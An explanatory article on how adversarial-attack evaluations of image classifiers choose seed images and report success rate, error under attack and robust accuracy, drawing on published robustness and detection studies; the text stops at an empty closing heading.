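# Choosing seed images for adversarial-attack evaluations: correct classification, attack cost and sample size

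## Adversarial attacks, seed images and the rates that are reported

An adversarial attack on an image classifier slightly alters an ordinary image so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers run such attacks to learn how easily a hostile person could fool a system and to estimate how badly a model can behave in the worst case. They usually report the outcome as a percentage. Its meaning depends on which images the attacks started from and how many there were, and evaluators do not agree on either point.

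### Classifiers, adversarial examples and seeds

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel brightness values and assigns it a label. The network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these into confidence scores, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest confidence score. The classification is correct if that label matches the one people gave the image.

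An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a model mislabels it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda and added a faint pattern computed from GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network. The pattern changed each input value by only 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a human. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%.

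The unaltered panda is the seed image, or seed. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses "seed" for the sample that the attacker perturbs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses "seed input", and others write "source image". This kind of seed is unrelated to the seed of a random-number generator, although some attacks also use random numbers.

### How much may change, and what counts as success

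Without a limit on the alteration the exercise would be pointless, since an attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change:

- The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ, however large each difference is.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the summed squared differences.
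- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many of them change.

Suppose an attacker changes three pixels of a greyscale image by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The change has size 3 in L0, 0.3 in L2 and 0.2 in L∞. These norms are easy to compute and make results comparable, though none of them measures what people notice.

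An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give one particular wrong label, such as "gibbon". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers tend to choose whichever kind gives the stronger result for their purpose. In their account, researchers proposing an attack usually run it targeted, because a method that can force a chosen label can also force some wrong label, while those proposing a defence usually test it against untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands these also withstands targeted ones.

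Tramèr and colleagues define an untargeted success as a label that differs from the true one, whereas the formula of Xu and colleagues requires a label that differs from the one the model gave the seed. The two conditions are the same for a correctly classified seed but not for a misclassified one. Under the true-label definition, a misclassified seed counts as a success before the attacker does anything. Under the changed-label definition, the attacker must still change the model's label, and changing it to the correct one could count as a success. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a correctly classified seed from the start. That requirement is common but not universal, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences.

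### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and so can calculate how any small change to the input would change the model's scores. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be the full set of confidence scores or just the label, and has to submit an input, look at the answer and try again. Each submission is a query, and the effort of a black-box attack is usually measured in queries. On small colour photographs with a typical L∞ budget, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they do not consider a black-box attack of more than 100,000 queries abnormal.

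Transfer lets an attacker avoid these queries. Images that fool one model often fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training data, so an attacker can build adversarial images on a substitute model and then submit them to the target. They usually work less well on the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a network that they had trained to resist adversarial images. It still classified 64.2% of test images correctly when the adversarial images were made on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the same kind of attack was run directly on the network.

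### Three ways to build an adversarial example

All three attacks described here are white-box and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number used in training that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

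The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda, uses that gradient once. It moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the seed, y its true label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a faint pattern can change the output so much. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. Because n is in the many thousands, this change can be large even when each pixel shifts only slightly.

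The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the one large step with many small ones. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped the result to keep it within the budget. Their rule for the number of steps gives 20 for a budget of 16 levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues run it, is nearly the same but begins at a random point inside the budget. They used between 7 and 100 steps, in some tests with 20 random starts per image. The computation required grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the number of starts.

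An optimisation attack turns the problem around. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, do not fix a budget and ask whether the label flips; they look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Their method minimises the sum

distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change and f is a function of the class scores that falls to zero or below exactly when the target label wins. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the search rushes to the target label and settles for a bigger change than it needed. The right value differs from image to image, so the attack has to search for it. In their comparison of different versions of f, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search over c with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which comes to 200,000 steps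 for one image and one target label. They add that 1,000 steps per round nearly always came close to the optimum.

Attacks that need more computation succeeded more often in tests by Xu and colleagues on handwritten digits. With changes of the same maximum size, FGSM fooled the model on 46% of the seeds and BIM on 91%. The L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack made the model give a chosen wrong label on 100% of the seeds, with smaller changes on average. On small colour photographs, FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and BIM 0.2, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took about 10 seconds in its L2 version and 225 in its L∞ version. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because timings depend heavily on the programming, but they said their L2 and L∞ attacks were roughly ten times slower than the iterated gradient attack.

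### Three collections of images

Most of the evidence comes from three public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, of which 10,000 form the test set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, and 10,000 of them are for testing. ImageNet, in the version most of these papers use, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers test on its 50,000 validation images.

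The datasets also differ in how often models misclassify images before any attack. The models that Xu and colleagues chose correctly classified 99.43% of the test images for MNIST, 94.84% for CIFAR-10 and 68.36% for ImageNet, where the model was a small network designed for mobile phones. The treatment of misclassified images therefore hardly matters on MNIST, but on ImageNet it can affect almost a third of the data.

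### Four rates from ten images

Take a test set of ten images and an untargeted attack with a fixed budget.

| Images | Label without attack | Label under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | correct |
| 5 to 8 | correct | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong |

*Clean accuracy*, a, is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

The *success rate on correct seeds*, s, is the share of images the model classifies correctly before the attack on which the attack then reaches its goal. This rate excludes images 9 and 10, which leaves 4 successes in 8 attempts, or 50%.

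*Error under attack* is the share of all test images that the model gets wrong when the attack is available. Images 9 and 10 count as errors, because an attacker could submit them unchanged and still get a wrong label. The rate is therefore 6 out of 10, or 60%.

*Robust accuracy*, r, is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Only images 1 to 4 qualify, so r is 40%.

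An image counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly and the attack then fails, so r = a × (1 − s), which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Any two of a, s and r usually determine the third, provided that all three refer to the same images. However, if a is zero, there are no correctly classified seeds and s is undefined. If s is 100%, r is zero whatever a is, so a cannot be recovered. One rate alone is not usually enough to determine the other two. For example, a second model that classified five of the ten images correctly and lost one of those five to the attack would also have a robust accuracy of 40%, but the success rate against it would be 20% instead of 50%.

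The same arithmetic applies to published results. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The error under attack was 54.2%, and the attack succeeded on about 47.5% of the correctly classified images (assuming that it pushed no misclassified image back to its true label). The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under 7-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

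### Which images, and how many

Evaluations differ in which images they use as seeds. Kurakin and colleagues computed accuracy under attack over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images, whether or not the model classified them correctly, but on ImageNet they used 1,000 images that the model had initially classified correctly. They did this because one of their measures tries every wrong label and records the one that is easiest to reach. For a misclassified image, that is the label the model already gives, so the distance is zero. Clean accuracy is lower on ImageNet, so many such zeros would have made the attack look better than it was.

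The evaluator must also decide how many seeds to attack. An attack that takes 225 seconds per image would need 26 days to cover the CIFAR-10 test set on the machine that Xu and colleagues used, while FGSM would need less than four minutes. They settled for the first 100 correctly predicted images of each dataset.

Researchers have defended four views on which images to use and how to count them. Some hold that only correctly classified images should serve as seeds, because an attack should not get credit for a mistake the model makes without it. Others would count every test image, because a wrong label is an error whether or not an attacker caused it. Those who compare several models often prefer the common correct set, the images that all the models classify correctly before the attack, so that every model is tested on the same seeds. The fourth view assumes an attacker who has many images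 but few queries, and who would therefore pick the seeds that take the fewest queries to attack.

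## The case for attacking only correctly classified images

If a classifier labels a photograph of a lorry "ship", a program that returns the photograph unchanged does as well on it as the best untargeted attack. A success rate should measure the mistakes an attack causes, and an attack can cause a mistake only on an image the model had classified correctly. On this view, the evaluator should discard the misclassified images before running the attack.

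Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, where they test a defence. Their method replaces a few randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly away from the main object, and then smooths the image to remove noise. This is meant to disrupt the attacker's pattern and restore the original label. They drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, and the network ResNet-50 classified 76% of them correctly. They write that, under the usual definition, an attack on any misclassified image succeeds "by default". They excluded those images because a success that requires no change to the image is not evidence of the strength of an attack or a defence. This left about 760 seeds, on which the undefended network's accuracy was 100% by construction.

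The filter also makes sense when evaluating defences. Prakash and colleagues want the defended model to give an altered image the label that the original model gave the unaltered one. The original model labelled the lorry "ship", so a defence that worked perfectly would restore that wrong label, and the evaluator would have no good way to score it.

### How much the model's own errors add

The size of the effect follows from the rates already defined. Take N test images, of which the model classifies a share a correctly, and an untargeted attack that succeeds on a share s of those. The attack causes a·s·N new errors. The model had already made (1 − a)·N errors, and the calculation assumes that these images stay misclassified. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

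error under attack = (1 − a) + a·s = 1 − a(1 − s)

The term 1 − a does not depend on the attack, since an attack that left every image unchanged would still score 1 − a. The other term is the success rate on correctly classified seeds multiplied by the clean accuracy, a.

The three models that Xu and colleagues attacked show how much this matters in practice. The table applies the formula to their clean accuracies.

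| Success rate on correct seeds | Error under attack, MNIST (a = 99.43%) | Error under attack, CIFAR-10 (a = 94.84%) | Error under attack, ImageNet (a = 68.36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 93.2% |

When seeds the model already misclassifies count as successes, a useless attack on MobileNet, the ImageNet model, scores 31.6%. An attack that fools the model on half of the correctly classified seeds scores 65.8%, but nearly half of those errors would occur without the attack. On MNIST the same two attacks score 0.6% and 50.3%, so excluding misclassified seeds hardly changes the results there.

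Counting images the model already misclassified as successes also distorts comparisons between attacks. If an attack's success rate on correctly classified seeds rises 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%, the ImageNet model's error under attack rises by only 27. Comparisons between models are distorted too. An attack that fools MobileNet on 40% of its correctly classified seeds and one that fools the MNIST model on 59% both produce an error under attack of about 59%. The first attack is considerably weaker, but the error rates match because MobileNet misclassifies more images before any attack.

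An evaluator who knows the clean accuracy a on the same images can separate the attack's successes from the model's own errors, because the success rate on correctly classified images is s = 1 − (1 − error under attack)/a. The argument for filtering is therefore strongest against papers that report only the combined error. It also applies to measuring an attack's strength rather than to comparing models. Ranking models by how many images they still classify correctly under attack requires robust accuracy, which includes each model's own errors, and filtering separately for each model gives different models different seeds.

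The assumption that misclassified images stay misclassified holds if the attacker may submit the original image. It can fail if a program alters every image and then measures accuracy on the results, because some alterations may happen to produce the true label. If this happened to a share g of the misclassified images, the error would fall by g(1 − a). For MobileNet, with g at 5%, the drop would be 1.6 percentage points.

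### Smaller changes on average

Free successes also lower the average size of the change, which is why Carlini and Wagner filtered their ImageNet seeds. On 100 ImageNet seeds that MobileNet classified correctly, the basic iterative method succeeded every time in the tests by Xu and colleagues, with a mean L2 change of 1.406. Suppose that they had drawn the seeds from the whole validation set and stopped each attack as soon as the label was wrong. About 31.64% of the seeds would have needed no change and entered the average as zeros:

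0.6836 × 1.406 + 0.3164 × 0 ≈ 0.96

Assuming the 100 seeds are typical of all the images that MobileNet classifies correctly, the mean falls by almost a third even though the attack is the same. On the MNIST model, the mean would fall by about 0.6%.

The distortion is larger for a weaker attack, because the zeros make up more of its successes. If an attack succeeded on half of the correct seeds, again with a mean change of 1.406, the average over all its successes would be only 0.73. Reporting the median does not help much. With 31.64% of the values at zero and every attack successful, the median of the whole set is roughly the 27th percentile of the changes on correct seeds. Misclassified images also lower the average running time and query count, because the attack can stop almost at once on them.

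### Targeted attacks

A wrong label does not normally help a targeted attack. If the model classifies a lorry as a ship and the attacker wants "cat", the attack still has to change the label to "cat". The exception is an image whose wrong label is already the target. Whether this can occur depends on how the evaluator picks targets. Xu and colleagues targeted either the class that follows the true one in the numbered list of classes or the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. Under the "next class" rule, a handwritten 4 that the model classifies as a 5 already meets the goal. No image can do so under the "least likely" rule, because the model never assigns the label to which it gives the lowest probability.

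The case for the filter is weaker in a targeted test because it removes few successes that required no attack. It still ensures that every attack starts from an image that the model labels correctly.

Targeted success rates also do not fit the formula for error under attack, because an attack can miss its target and still make the model misclassify the image. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a small number of pixels chosen for their influence on the class scores. On 100 MNIST seeds, it moved 48 to the least likely class and 12 to some other wrong class, while 40 kept their true label. Using 48% in the formula gives an error under attack of 48.3%, while using 60%, the share of seeds that lost their true label, gives 60.2%.

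### What "correct" means

Under the changed-label definition, an attack succeeds when the model's label differs from the one it gave the unaltered image. Every image therefore qualifies as a seed, and an unaltered image can never count as a success. Prakash and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. Their formula for an adversarial example uses this definition, but they later describe an unaltered image counting as a success, which is possible only when success is judged against the true label.

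Using the model's own prediction as the label is convenient for unlabelled images, but it measures whether the output is stable, not whether it is correct.

On ImageNet, the evaluator must also decide whether to define correct classification by top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the model's highest-scoring class is the true one, and top-5 accuracy if the true class is among the five highest. MobileNet's top-1 accuracy is 68.36% and its top-5 accuracy is 88.25%, so using top-5 adds about 20 images per hundred to the pool of seeds.

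The rule for choosing seeds has to match the rule for success. Suppose an evaluator selects seeds by top-5 accuracy but counts any wrong top-1 label as a success. Images whose true class ranked second to fifth would then count as successes before any attack. For MobileNet, they would make up 22.5% of the seeds, so the filter would leave most of the problem unsolved.

Prakash and colleagues chose top-1. They point out that it makes attacks easier, since many ImageNet classes are closely related and an attacker can succeed by changing the label from Indian elephant to African elephant. In their tests, the wrong label after an attack was the model's second-ranked class for the original image nearly 40% of the time. Top-1 is the harder test for a defence, which must recover the exact class.

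### Models that give different answers on different runs

A model that uses random numbers may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the set of correctly classified images is partly random. The pixel-replacing defence works this way. Prakash and colleagues chose their seeds with the undefended network, which gives the same answer every time. With the defence on and no attack, a single run classified 98.3% of those seeds correctly, and a majority vote over ten runs classified 98.9% correctly. Even after the filter, an attack that changed nothing would therefore count as successful on 1.7% of the seeds against a single run.

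The effect is small when 100 pixels are replaced, as in the figures above, but it grows with the amount of randomness. In a separate test of settings, accuracy on unattacked seeds in a single run fell to 94.7% with 1,000 replacements and to 80.3% with 10,000. At the last setting, the model misclassified almost a fifth of the seeds chosen as correctly classified, and these would count as successes without any attack.

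Selecting seeds with the defended model itself is better, though one run is not enough. An image the model classifies correctly nine times in ten will usually pass a single run, but it then has a one-in-ten chance of being misclassified on the next run without any attack. An evaluator can keep only images the model classifies correctly in most of several runs, or can run the model again on the unaltered seeds and report its error rate as a baseline.

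Choosing seeds with the undefended network also hides any improvement from the defence. The defended model may have correctly classified some of the 240 images that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the test excluded those images. Its 98.9% accuracy on the other 76% means that it classified at least 75.2% of the original 1,000 images correctly. This is not enough to tell whether it did better or worse than the undefended network's 76%.

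### Failed attacks in tests of detectors

A detector tries to tell altered images from ordinary ones, so its test data must contain both. Even when every seed is correctly classified, the evaluator must decide which altered images to include, because some attacks fail and the model still classifies the altered image correctly. The evaluator can count such an image as adversarial because someone tampered with it, or leave it out because it did not fool the model.

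Xu and colleagues' detector compares the model's confidence scores for an image with its scores for a simplified copy, which has fewer colours or less fine detail, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. They put failed attacks in a separate group because an alarm on a failed attack can warn the operator early, whereas an alarm on an ordinary image is always unwanted. On ImageNet, the detector flagged 85.94% of the successful adversarial images, 25.00% of the failed ones and 8.33% of ordinary images. The lower rate for failed attacks than for successful ones makes sense, because an alteration that did not change the label has usually moved the scores less.

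The 25% figure is uncertain because fewer than 30 of the 900 altered ImageNet images were failed attacks, and only about half of the data went into the final test. Even so, a gap this large would make a detector's overall score depend heavily on how often the attack succeeds. If an attack succeeded half the time, the detector would still catch 86% of the successful attacks, but its overall detection rate on ImageNet would be about 55%.

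In a published comparison with MagNet, a rival detector, leaving out failed attacks raised both detectors' rates on MNIST. With both set to give false alarms on 0.40% of ordinary images, the method of Xu and colleagues caught 69.08% of all altered images but 78.75% of the successful ones. MagNet's rate rose from 91.77% to 95.61%. On CIFAR-10, leaving out failed attacks changed either detector's rate by about one percentage point at most.

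Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, attacked only the 9,195 CIFAR-10 test images that their network classified correctly (an accuracy of 91.95%). They labelled every altered image adversarial, both when training their detectors and when testing them. This hardly mattered for two of their three attacks, because the network's accuracy on the altered images was below 1%. But the fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 78.87% of the seeds. The network still classified more than 1,900 of its altered images correctly, and the detector had to learn to flag those too. Steinberg and Munro say that the consequences need further study.

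Their ordinary images came from the same correctly classified set, so the tests could not measure false alarms on unaltered images that the model misclassifies. A deployed detector will also encounter such images, and one that reacts to unusual or inconsistent outputs could well raise more false alarms on them.

### The definition in recent papers

The restriction to correct seeds has spread well beyond photographs. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attack models that answer questions about a video from its pictures and its sound. The attacker alters only the sound, and learns one disturbance that is meant to work on many clips. If f(x) is the model's answer to an unaltered example, f(x̃) its answer after the attack, and y the right answer, their success rate is

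success rate = Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the fraction is the rate s, computed over questions instead of images.

Their results can be used to check the formula for error under attack. On AVQA, a multiple-choice test about videos, the main model answered 95.6% of the questions correctly without an attack, and the strongest attack had a success rate of 96.03%. The formula predicts a remaining accuracy of 0.956 × (1 − 0.9603), or 3.8%, and the reported accuracy was 3.9%. For an attack on the part of the model that processes sound, the formula predicts 10.4%, and the reported accuracy was 11%. Rounding explains part of these differences. The model may also have correctly answered a few questions under attack that it had first answered wrongly, which can easily happen by luck in a multiple-choice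 test.

Excluding questions the model already gets wrong makes little difference when clean accuracy is 95.6%, but the same model's clean accuracy was 80.7% on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. The strongest attack, which Hussain and colleagues had trained on the other dataset, succeeded on only 13.80% of the correctly answered questions. Counted over all questions, the error rate under attack would be about 30.4%, including 19.3 percentage points from the model's own mistakes, which would make a weak attack look more than twice as successful as it was.

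Correctness is harder to establish for free-form answers. For AVSD, a dataset on which the models describe videos in words, Hussain and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and counted a success when its verdict changed from correct to incorrect. If the judge is inconsistent, some verdicts will change without any attack, much as the labels of a randomised classifier do, and the filter cannot remove those changes. Judging the same unattacked answers twice would give an estimate of their number.

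Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction for radar images in *SAIPAS* and call it the "fooling rate". They simulate placing metal reflectors on and around military vehicles so that a classifier mislabels the vehicles from any direction. They use "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably, although an error rate over all images would also include the model's own errors. This matters little here because their five classifiers have test accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%, so the filter removes at most about one image in a hundred. Their main result, an average fooling rate of 69.1% with four reflectors against a classifier with 99.6% accuracy, would be about 69.2% if reported as error under attack.

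Lemeire and colleagues also put the four reflectors in random positions, spaced so that at least one would be visible from every side. The average fooling rate was 7.4%. All of those errors were on images that the classifier had got right, so they passed the filter even though no one had chosen the positions to fool the classifier. Starting from correct seeds removes the errors that a model makes on unaltered images, but not those that a random alteration of similar size would cause. An evaluator also needs a control with random changes to separate those errors from the effect of the attacker's skill.

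## The case for counting every test image

A wrong label can harm the people who rely on a classifier, whether or not an attacker caused it. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding whether to install a defence, wants to know how many images the model will still classify correctly under attack. Robust accuracy measures this because its denominator is the whole test set. The success rate on correct seeds divides only by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, so a ranking based on it can put the worse model first.

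### How the ranking reverses

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack against two models on the same 1,000 test images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 950 (a = 95%) | 600 (a = 60%) |
| Correct seeds that the attack fools | 380 (s = 40%) | 120 (s = 20%) |
| Still correct under attack | 570 (r = 57%) | 480 (r = 48%) |
| Wrong under attack | 430 | 520 |

Under attack, B mislabels 520 images and A mislabels 430. B still looks like the better model by success rate, because the attack succeeds half as often on it. The attack adds fewer errors to B, but B already mislabels 400 images without it. For B to match A's robust accuracy, the attack's success rate on B would have to fall to 5%. Even if no attack succeeded, B's robust accuracy could not exceed 60%.

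A defence can lower the success rate without protecting any image. Suppose someone modifies model A so that it misclassifies, even without an attack, 200 of the 380 images that the attack used to fool. Clean accuracy drops from 95% to 75%. The attack now succeeds on 180 of 750 correct seeds, so s drops from 40% to 24%, while robust accuracy stays at 57%. The change made the model less accurate and no more robust, but it would look like a large improvement in a paper that reported only s. In the extreme case, a program that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and no attack can succeed against it.

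Real defences often reduce accuracy on clean images. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that every CIFAR-10 model with high robustness to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 was noticeably less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. But their best model for L2 changes was more accurate on clean images than an ordinary network (95.74% versus 94.78%), and its robust accuracy was 82.32%, compared with zero for the ordinary network.

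The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy and prints clean accuracy beside it. Croce and colleagues test each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and if another evaluation gives a lower figure they list that too. These were the top three CIFAR-10 entries for L∞ changes in 2021, with the success rate worked out from the other two columns:

| Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Success rate on correct seeds |
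|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 88.50% | 64.64% | 27.0% |

Ranking the three by success rate would reverse their order. The gaps in the last column are less than one percentage point, so the choice of measure matters far less here than in the invented example, where clean accuracies are 35 points apart.

Running compute-intensive attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images was not feasible, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and use them for every entry. All the ImageNet models therefore have the same denominator, regardless of which images each one classifies correctly.

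### Skipping images without dropping them from the count

An evaluator can count every test image without attacking every one. An untargeted attacker gains nothing by altering an image that the model already mislabels, so the evaluator can record an error and skip the attack. Robust accuracy is the same as long as the image stays in the denominator. In the example above, the evaluator could skip 50 images for model A and 400 for model B and still report 570 and 480 out of 1,000.

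People who prefer the success rate and people who prefer robust accuracy can therefore attack the same images. They disagree about which number to divide by.

A small ImageNet network that Croce and colleagues used to time their benchmark shows how much the denominator matters. It classified 2,646 of the 5,000 images (52.92%) correctly, and about 1,266 of those were still correct under AutoAttack. Dividing by 5,000 gives a robust accuracy of 25.3%, while dividing by 2,646 gives 47.8%, which is 1 − s. The second figure is a legitimate measure of how well the model's correct labels withstand attack, but calling it "accuracy under attack" would make the model look almost twice as good as it does on the leaderboard. The accuracies Prakash and colleagues reported for their filtered seeds, on which the undefended network starts at 100%, are of this kind and are not directly comparable with leaderboard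 figures.

The shortcut is exact only if the attacker may submit the original image and the model gives the same answer every time. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from the leaderboard and note that even the definition of robust accuracy is different for such models. The clean run and the attack should also use the same software. When Croce and colleagues switched between versions of two standard libraries, a model's clean accuracy on the 5,000 images changed by up to 0.16%, or eight images.

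### An attacker who changes nothing

Another argument for counting misclassified images comes from security. An attacker who wants any error can find an image the model already gets wrong and submit it unaltered. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and call the method the "test set attack". The attacker can try a single random image or keep submitting test images until the model makes a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, because each had some error on its test set. Their definition of an adversarial example depends on an adversary having supplied it, so an unaltered image can qualify.

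The chance that a model misclassifies one random test image is 1 − a, which is 5% for model A and 40% for model B. With ten random images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − a¹⁰, or about 40% for A and over 99% for B. A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore makes the model easier to attack in this way. The top L∞ entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the most robust model, misclassifies 7.77% of clean images, compared with 5.22% for the ordinary network with no defence. A test set attack using one random image is therefore about one and a half times as likely to succeed against the robust model.

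Finding such errors takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that classifies photographs as showing a hot dog or not. Some were fairly plain photographs of objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

An obvious objection is that this measures ordinary error. The chance of success on one try is 1 − a, which readers can already calculate from any paper that reports clean accuracy, and it does not measure the strength of a method for altering images. The test set attack is also useful only to an attacker who does not care which image is misclassified. Gilmer and colleagues describe one who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. That attacker has to get the match itself through, so a misclassified image of something else is no help.

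The reply is a sound objection to using the test set attack to compare attack methods, but it does not justify leaving these images out when evaluating a defence. If the filter misses the unaltered boxing match, the pirate has still got through, and the filter's owner would want that failure counted.

Gilmer and his co-authors do not entirely agree on how much weight clean errors deserve in a security test. Their joint summary advises readers to assume that a higher test error makes a system less secure. In a separate passage, Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, argues that a benchmark's test set does not necessarily resemble the inputs that a deployed model receives. He adds that it matters for security whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it at will and use it against other models. A count of natural errors would miss the danger from the fast gradient sign method, which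 finds errors in most undefended networks with very high probability even though the altered images it produces make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images.

Goodfellow would have evaluators weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how the model will be used. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, and otherwise the inputs resemble the test set, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p)·a + p·r = a(1 − p·s)

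Model A beats model B on this measure whatever p is, but other choices depend on p. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reprint, a network defended with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A third network was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than the ALP network on clean images and more robust than the undefended one. By the same formula, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy would make fewer errors than the top L∞ entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard if attackers were present less than about 3.7% of the time. The success rate alone is not enough for any of these calculations.

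### What evaluators should publish

Carlini and colleagues list clean accuracy among the items that can invalidate a robustness claim if an evaluator gets them wrong. They reason that if attacks are rare and errors under attack are not very harmful, a user may be unwilling to give up any clean accuracy for protection.

Some defended models refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. Dropping the refused images from the count would inflate accuracy, just as dropping the misclassified ones does. For these models, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the rule for refusing becomes stricter.

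They also ask for two curves, one for accuracy and one for the attack's success rate, instead of a single result at one perturbation budget. At a budget of zero, the accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy a, and a success rate computed on correctly classified seeds starts at zero. Both curves should continue until the attack succeeds every time, because an attack that still fails with an unlimited budget must contain a mistake. If the attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image, the evaluator can draw the curves with little extra work by sorting the images by the size of that change and finding the share below each budget.

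When an evaluation uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results image by image. Suppose that, out of 100 correctly classified seed images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 and another on images 21 to 60. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who runs both succeeds on 60 images. An image should therefore count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Evaluators should report the attacks and their settings, especially the number of steps, and release the code and trained model so that others can check the results.

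Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report clean accuracy (a), success rate (s) and robust accuracy together in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which tests whether larger images are easier to attack. They took three collections of photographs and computer-generated pictures, made copies at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They ran untargeted attacks only on the images that a network classified correctly, then divided the number still classified correctly by the size of the whole test set. Their robust accuracy is therefore exactly a(1 − s).

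Judged by success rate, larger images were easier to attack at every budget. For the most robust model at each size, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool 90% of the correct seeds was between about 6 and more than 20 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. Judged by error under attack, the result depended on the budget. The models for small images tended to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the models for large images could still be more accurate overall when the changes were very small, but they lost that advantage as the changes grew. A reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that smaller images are safer at every budget.

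For targeted attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a looser filter. They left out only images that belonged to the target class or that the model already assigned to it, so images misclassified as any other class stayed in.

### When the unaltered images are missing

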